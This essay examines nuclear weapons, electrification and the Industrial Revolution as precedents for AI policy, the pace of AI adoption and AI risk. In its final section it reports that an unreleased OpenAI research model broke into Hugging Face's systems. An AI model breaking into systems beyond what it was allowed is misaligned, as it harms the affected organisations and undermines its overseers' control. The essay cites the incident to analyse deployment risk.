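The third claim is a recommendation, so it needs a forecast to support it. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, it described the aim as "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The following February, Gibbons reports, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A forecast that would justify the policy might be: "The United States got the bomb first because its government put enormous resources into one secret programme. The same method would work for AI. If Congress funds such a programme, the United States will have AI that exceeds people at most tasks at least two years before China does." The two-year figure is again invented, but the reason for racing is to gain some such lead.

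Ord's account supports the first sentence. For three years the American effort made little progress under a badly run committee and spent about $15 million. Groves took charge in September 1942, and the programme received top priority. It spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years and employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in 2016 dollars. A few American technology companies now spend several times that on data centres every year. In 1942 the physicists had a promising idea but too little money, and only a government could supply the rest. That reason for a government programme is largely missing today. Participants in a March 2026 workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) made the related point that states developed and controlled nuclear technology, while private companies drive AI.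 A government programme could still help in other ways, such as speeding up the supply of electricity, pooling the companies' chips or guarding them against spies. But anyone who wants a programme for those reasons should argue from present shortages, because the Manhattan Project is no evidence that they exist.

The bomb project also had a clear goal. By 1941 British scientists had estimated, to within a factor of about six, how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how large the explosion would be. They underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40, but they knew what they were trying to build. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about what would count as success.

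The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies did so little to spy on the German effort until late in the war. A country that starts a similar project for AI should at least find out whether its rival is really racing.

### What secrecy achieved

A two-year lead is worth little if rivals can steal the results. Soviet agents had obtained a summary of the main British report by September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists did. In 1943 they learned that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and in 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them a very detailed description of the bomb design used on Nagasaki. By one Soviet estimate, the spies obtained 10,000 typed pages in total. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one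 or two years.

Without the spies, the Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949, so better secrecy could have gained one or two years. The lead was four years for the first bomb, but only about one year for the first weapon that used fusion and one year for intercontinental missiles.

Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it was no use in a reactor, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies kept sabotaging. The physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish the correct measurement. But Soviet scientists published a similar one in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it. It is therefore hard to say whether the German error went uncorrected because of Szilard's efforts or German carelessness.

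Efforts to keep the Manhattan Project secret revealed some information about it. Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing. Three days after bombing Nagasaki, the United States released an official history of the project. The second version omitted a sentence about a reactor problem, which the Soviets found by comparing the two. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could work, and the United States revealed that at Hiroshima. A government with a secret AI programme would face a similar problem as soon as it used the system for anything visible.

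Ord guesses that an AI breakthrough would take between two months and two years to reach rivals, even with security like that at Los Alamos. He bases this guess on one rivalry, in which many of the spies acted out of sympathy for communism. Today's spies might have different motives, but smuggling out a file would be easier for them than describing a bomb was for Fuchs.

The value of the lead is also unclear. In late 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, decided to try cooperation after finding that the American monopoly was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads between them.

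Crash programmes look less reliable when other examples are included. All five major powers in the war attempted a bomb, and only the American programme finished one before the war ended. Most of the others never received serious funding, so they are not quite fair comparisons. Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer one because it had the government's full backing. It was launched in 1982 as a ten-year national effort to build intelligent computers, and it fell far short of its planners' hopes. People rarely propose a Fifth Generation project for AI, which is a simple case of selecting precedents by their outcome.

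The comparison also suits the people who make it. Wright's department runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, including Oak Ridge, and would probably lead a second Manhattan Project. As Tooze observed, people who tell the project's story tend to say less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which would be hard during a race. But she finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that many other people may then misuse. In both cases one person has enormous responsibility. A national programme would move the decision to release a model from company offices to the White House, but would not by itself involve more people in making it.

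### The lesson depends on the year

Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons also has to choose a moment in nuclear history, and the choice can settle the conclusion in advance.

| Year | What happened | The lesson people can draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | French physicists published evidence for a nuclear chain reaction, against Szilard's wishes | Scientists can't keep a dangerous discovery quiet |
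| 1946 | The Baruch Plan failed | Rivals will not accept international control |
| 1957 | Governments founded the IAEA in the middle of the Cold War | Rivals can agree on modest inspections if they also gain something |
| 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Rivals can work together to keep a technology from everyone else |

Each lesson fits the year it is drawn from. In April 1939, a week after the second French article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. By 1957 both superpowers had large programmes and wanted to sell or share civilian reactors, so they could offer reactors in return for inspection. By 1968 each could destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the same power. Boudreaux and colleagues think this shared vulnerability made the treaty possible, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until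 the major powers reach a comparable understanding of what a stable balance would be.

The present has something in common with each of the four years. AI researchers publish much of their work, as nuclear physicists did in 1939. The United States and China distrust each other, as the superpowers did in 1946, but neither has a monopoly on AI. Both countries have advanced AI, and both have some interest in keeping the most dangerous kinds from terrorists, as in 1968, but neither believes that AI has made it as vulnerable as nuclear missiles did. Anyone who uses one of these years as a precedent should say which cause from that year is present now.

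The lesson drawn from the precedent also depends on where the story ends. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, but Los Alamos National Laboratory credits it with a legacy in today's nuclear safeguards. Viewed from 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, the plan looks more like a first draft than a failure. That reading is encouraging only because the world avoided nuclear war in the 22 years in between, which included the Cuban missile crisis.

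### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China had already agreed not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which guests discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In September 2026, after a summit, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November.

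These talks are evidence against the most pessimistic use of the 1946 analogy, which holds that rivals cannot even discuss control of a powerful technology. They are much weaker evidence on the first claim, because neither side has asked the other to accept a permanent disadvantage. Stalin agreed to create the UN Atomic Energy Commission in December 1945, and a year later his delegate blocked the plan that came out of it. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which was useful in a crisis but did not limit either side's weapons. A joint test of a method for checking chips would be much better evidence, since governments rarely let a rival's experts near sensitive equipment just for show.

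| Claim | Verdict | Fact that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals reject controls that lock in a leader's advantage | Plausible, but the Baruch Plan adds little support because it would probably have failed anyway | Soviet records showing that Stalin would have accepted a plan in which the Americans disarmed first |
| An international body could verify limits on AI | Supported for very large training runs, if the technical preparations succeed; unsupported for copies of finished models | A developer trains a leading model on few enough chips to hide |
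| Governments should run a Manhattan Project for AI | Weak, because money is no longer the main thing missing and secrecy bought only a short lead | Evidence that an obstacle only a government can remove is holding back AI development |

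## Worked check: electricity and the Industrial Revolution as precedents for the pace of AI

People who cite nuclear weapons as a precedent mostly want special controls on AI, while people who think ordinary rules will be enough tend to cite electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument from electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will transform the economy slowly, "on the timescale of decades". They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

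*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies build products from it, such as an AI code editor. Individuals learn to use the products, for example to create simple apps. Finally, organisations and laws change to suit the products. The examples come from Narayanan's slides on the paper. Better models speed up the first stage, but each of the others has its own speed limit.

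In their later guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this causal chain may strike readers as "almost tautological". A near-tautology can't establish how long the chain takes. The claim that it takes "decades" comes from history, so that is the claim to check.

Readers often merge two claims, which we can write out separately:

- **Pace:** "Electric motors took about forty years to raise productivity sharply in American factories, because owners had to rebuild the factories, find suitable workers and wait for cheap power. AI also requires firms to reorganise. So AI will not double the growth rate of American productivity before 2042, twenty years after the release of ChatGPT."
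- **Risk:** "Because AI will spread slowly, people will discover its dangers while few depend on it, and will have time to correct them. So AI will cause no catastrophe before 2042."

The doubling and the date are invented. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves largely separate their economic argument from their safety argument. The economic argument is that better models will not remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is mainly that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals. They point out that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

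### How factories went electric

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and drove the machines through leather belts, so one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the entire network turned all day, even when few machines were in use.

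American factories probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. For years, most owners who bought a motor put it where the engine had been. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft.

The big gains came when every machine had its own motor and factories could remove the shafts. Buildings could then be lighter and single-storey, machines could be arranged in the order materials passed through them, and one department could stop without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899, just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

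David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compare these dates with *total factor productivity*, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggested to them a common cause.

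The economic historian Paul David had already used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of that work, David linked about half of the 1920s acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

*A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* uses new estimates for 1899 to 1941 and finds slower productivity growth than earlier research did. It also finds many separate sources of innovation, and rejects the idea that growth came from one dominant technology such as electricity. If that is right, the boom of the 1920s is poor evidence of what electricity eventually achieved. The slow spread of the motors remains a fact whatever caused the boom.

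### Why it took so long

Most factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and replacing them early would have lost them money. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design an electric factory, and they learned it one site at a time.

Then investment boomed in the 1920s, so firms were putting up new buildings anyway. At the same time, mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to organise work well and keep reliable staff.

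David and Wright argue that the new factories also needed people who could learn a series of routines on the job, and that American employers treated a high school education as a sign of this ability. British factories electrified too, but apprenticeships there were declining and nothing adequate replaced them. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s.

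The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work influenced Narayanan and Kapoor, gives skills an even larger role. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gain most from a general technology by spreading it through the economy, whether or not they invented it. Around 1900 Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States had a wider base of ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring new machinery into many industries. On this view, the length of the delay depends partly on how many people can adapt a technology to everyday work.

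The British case also suggests that some countries and firms may take less than forty years. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of that decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If a few companies work out how to reorganise around AI, others may copy them quickly.

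### Three technologies, three delays

Steam and computers had delays, as electricity did. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. The table shows how much each delay depends on the starting date.

| Technology | Usual start | Visible gains | Delay | Delay from an earlier start |
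| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam | Watt's engine at work, 1776 | After 1830 | Over 50 years | Over 110 years from Newcomen's engine, 1712 |
| Electricity | Edison's power station, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years | About 50 years from Gramme's dynamo, 1871 |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s | About 25 years | Nearly 50 years from the first stored-program computer, 1948 |

Three cases with movable starting dates can't establish a trend. The first set of delays gets steadily shorter, which might suggest that AI will take 15 years or less, but with the earlier date for computers, their delay is about as long as electricity's.

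All three delays do exceed twenty years. The small-sample formula therefore gives (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or an 80 percent chance that AI's delay will too. That figure is probably somewhat high, because economists call something a general-purpose technology only once it has spread widely, and they study the most famous examples.

The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good precedent but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity grew rapidly after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that followed computers ended disappointingly early. The first shows that a future boom might owe little to AI, and the second shows that a long wait does not guarantee a large reward.

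David and Wright were cautious about forecasting from the history of electric motors. They thought it showed that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a boom must come or when, because the timing would depend on later decisions by companies and governments.

### Which causes of delay are still present

The marks in this table refer to the argument that AI will raise productivity slowly.

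| Cause of electricity's delay | What differs with AI | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old factories still worked | Firms can run AI on computers they already own | Weakening |
| Cheap power arrived late | The internet already reaches most workplaces, though new data centres take time to build | Weakening |
| Workers needed suitable skills | People can instruct AI in plain language, but someone has to check the results | Weakening |
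| People had to redesign the work | AI might do much of the redesigning | Breaking if it can; otherwise weakening |

Two further differences strengthen the argument. A steam engine eventually wore out, which gave its owner a reason to rebuild. Company records and procedures do not wear out in the same way, and David expected this to slow the reorganisation of office work. AI is also entering a far more regulated economy than that of 1900. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

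Software development provides the best evidence so far on whether redesign still causes delays. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone.

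With all three, developers made 180 percent more *commits*, the bundles of changes they save to a project. They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more finished releases. New apps also became more common in the big app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores studied.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for missing human work. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage in which code and human work matter equally and both start at 1, is:

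output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even infinite code would raise it only to 1.26. This is much like a factory putting an electric motor in the basement but keeping the old shafts.

The study was not an experiment, measured quality only indirectly, and did not cover software that companies write for their own use. Software is the most advanced use of generative AI, so other industries may be further behind.

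The same results contain evidence for a faster pace. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent, and the agents that work alongside developers raised them by another 20 percent. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Better tools have therefore already helped the same people finish more software, and the 30 percent excludes any later benefit from the most autonomous agents. This gain came within four years of the first popular tool, much faster than a factory owner in 1886 would have expected.

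Adoption figures need the same care. In late 1886, four years after Edison began selling power, about 250 of the first reliable motors above one horsepower were running in American cities. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, more than a billion people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that access is not the same as use. In 2025 they reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, on any given day, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them. They also cited a survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent in a year.

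These figures are now old, and the first also weakens the case for slow adoption. When OpenAI's next product chose the model automatically, use of thinking models rose dramatically. Use had been low partly because people did not bother to open a menu and choose one. Companies will find some obstacles harder to remove, such as medical liability and hospitals' reluctance to reorganise their wards.

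### AI that speeds up its own improvement

The most important difference between the two cases is that AI may be able to invent a better motor and plan a better factory, neither of which an electric motor could do.

AI tools probably already speed up part of AI research, because researchers write a lot of code. But research also involves deciding which experiments to run and judging the results, and faster coding does not speed up those steps. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology that researchers were "nowhere close" to it, but that was more than a year ago.

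If AI instantly did a quarter of the research work, measured by the time people would have needed, and people did the rest at the old speed, the work would take 75 percent as long. Research would therefore go at most 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. If AI's share reached 90 percent, the limit would be ten times. A modest speedup could thus become very large if the share kept rising, though the last tasks left to people may also be the hardest.

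Makrehchi proposes that AI would break with past technologies if AI systems materially improved their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. The oversight condition is too strict for judging pace, because research could go ten times as fast while humans still supervised it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger reason to expect a slow pace even if research speeds up. They argue that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Faster research would then produce better models without making a hospital reorganise any sooner. Self-improvement is a critical difference for the pace claim only if the better models can also do the slow work, such as checking results and redesigning jobs. The release figures suggest they can do some of it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor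 concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

We can now adjust the 80 percent probability of a long delay, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Suppose AI's fast start, including its rapid spread and the early rise in software releases, is two to four times as likely if AI will raise productivity within twenty years as if it won't. The odds of a long delay then fall to between 2 to 1 and even, and the probability to between 67 and 50 percent. The two-to-four range is illustrative, but the pace claim seems somewhat more likely than not to be right, though far too uncertain to be a safe assumption for planning.

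A supporter of the claim should also say what would change their mind. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect anyone's view of their thesis, because it concerns impacts, not capabilities. That is consistent, but it rules out most AI news as evidence. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. This commitment is useful, but people could argue for years over whether a given assistant qualifies.

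They have made a clearer prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The best AI bots already roughly match professional forecasters, so the prediction may soon prove wrong.

### The same revolution as an explosion

People who expect AI to transform the economy abruptly also cite the Industrial Revolution. The Economist's *The AI boom* observes that the sustained growth of the steam age and its later acceleration were themselves unprecedented. *Explosive growth from substitution* builds a causal argument on this observation, using a 2025 study of the British economy by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson.

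From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and stock of capital all grew quickly, but its amount of land did not. The growing scarcity of land should have sent rents soaring. They stayed nearly flat, which implies that the economy had come to depend less on land. The likely reason is that coal replaced wood, animal feed and other things that people had needed land to produce. Growth accelerated once steam power had made land less of a constraint.

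In this analogy, labour today corresponds to land. AI would remove the limit set by labour if AI services became a large part of the economy and the whole chain that supplies them, from chip factories to power stations, needed few workers. The essay concedes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and that no serious research has measured how much labour the AI supply chain uses. Until someone measures this, the second cause belongs in the "unclear" column.

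The two readings of the Industrial Revolution conflict much less than they seem to, because one measures the years between an invention and its effect on productivity, while the other compares growth before and after the change, over centuries. Suppose growth in income per person rises from 0.2 to 1 percent a year. Incomes that used to double in about 350 years now double in 70. On a chart that covers a thousand years this looks like an explosion, but someone who lived through it would have seen incomes rise by 1 percent a year.

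So two people can be right about the same decades and still draw different lessons, concluding that AI will be slow if they pick the delay as the outcome, or that it will be dramatic if they pick the growth rate. *Explosive growth from substitution* even lists "normal technology" views as compatible with its argument, because the argument does not require labour to be replaced at any particular speed.

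The precedent therefore supports the claim that a technology can permanently raise the growth rate by removing an old limit, but it gives little support to the growth rates some people expect from AI. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, and Britain never came close to that. Anyone who predicts growth that fast has to argue from things AI could do that steam could not, such as running factories that build more factories.

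### Harms that need few users

The risk claim adds a step to the pace claim by assuming that people use the time slow adoption gives them to make the technology safe. Industrial history only partly supports this, because decades of warning helped only after people with power decided to act. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Britain had no factory inspectors until 1833. British workers' real wages also barely rose during roughly the first fifty years of industrialisation.

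The claim also assumes that harm grows with adoption. That was true of electric wiring, since a town with ten electrified houses could have at most ten electrical house fires. It is also true of some effects of AI, including job losses and data centres' energy use. For harms like these, the precedent is reasonable evidence that people will have warning.

Other harms need hardly any adoption. A small group might use one capable model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, even if most companies had barely begun to use AI. The attackers would face practical difficulties, such as obtaining materials and learning to handle them, and defenders would have AI too, but none of this depends on how long hospitals and law firms take to reorganise. For this kind of harm, the disanalogy is critical because slow adoption, the supposed cause of safety, would not prevent it.

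Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had not been released to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that letting an agent act inside a test environment is a kind of deployment. If so, deployment can happen the day a company finishes a model, and a slow spread through the economy gives nobody extra time.

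This affects the legal advice some people draw from the argument. The Jotwell review calls new laws against catastrophe premature but makes an exception for laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and labour displacement. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect time to deal with labour displacement. But an unreleased model could do serious damage before it has any customers, so slow adoption is a poor reason to postpone rules for it.

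The electricity precedent therefore supports the risk claim much less than the pace claim. That does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety, because they rely mainly on a separate argument that people can control AI systems. Whether those controls would hold depends on computer security and how AI models behave, so it cannot be judged from the history of factory motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend *resilience*, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, which could help against attacks by a few people.
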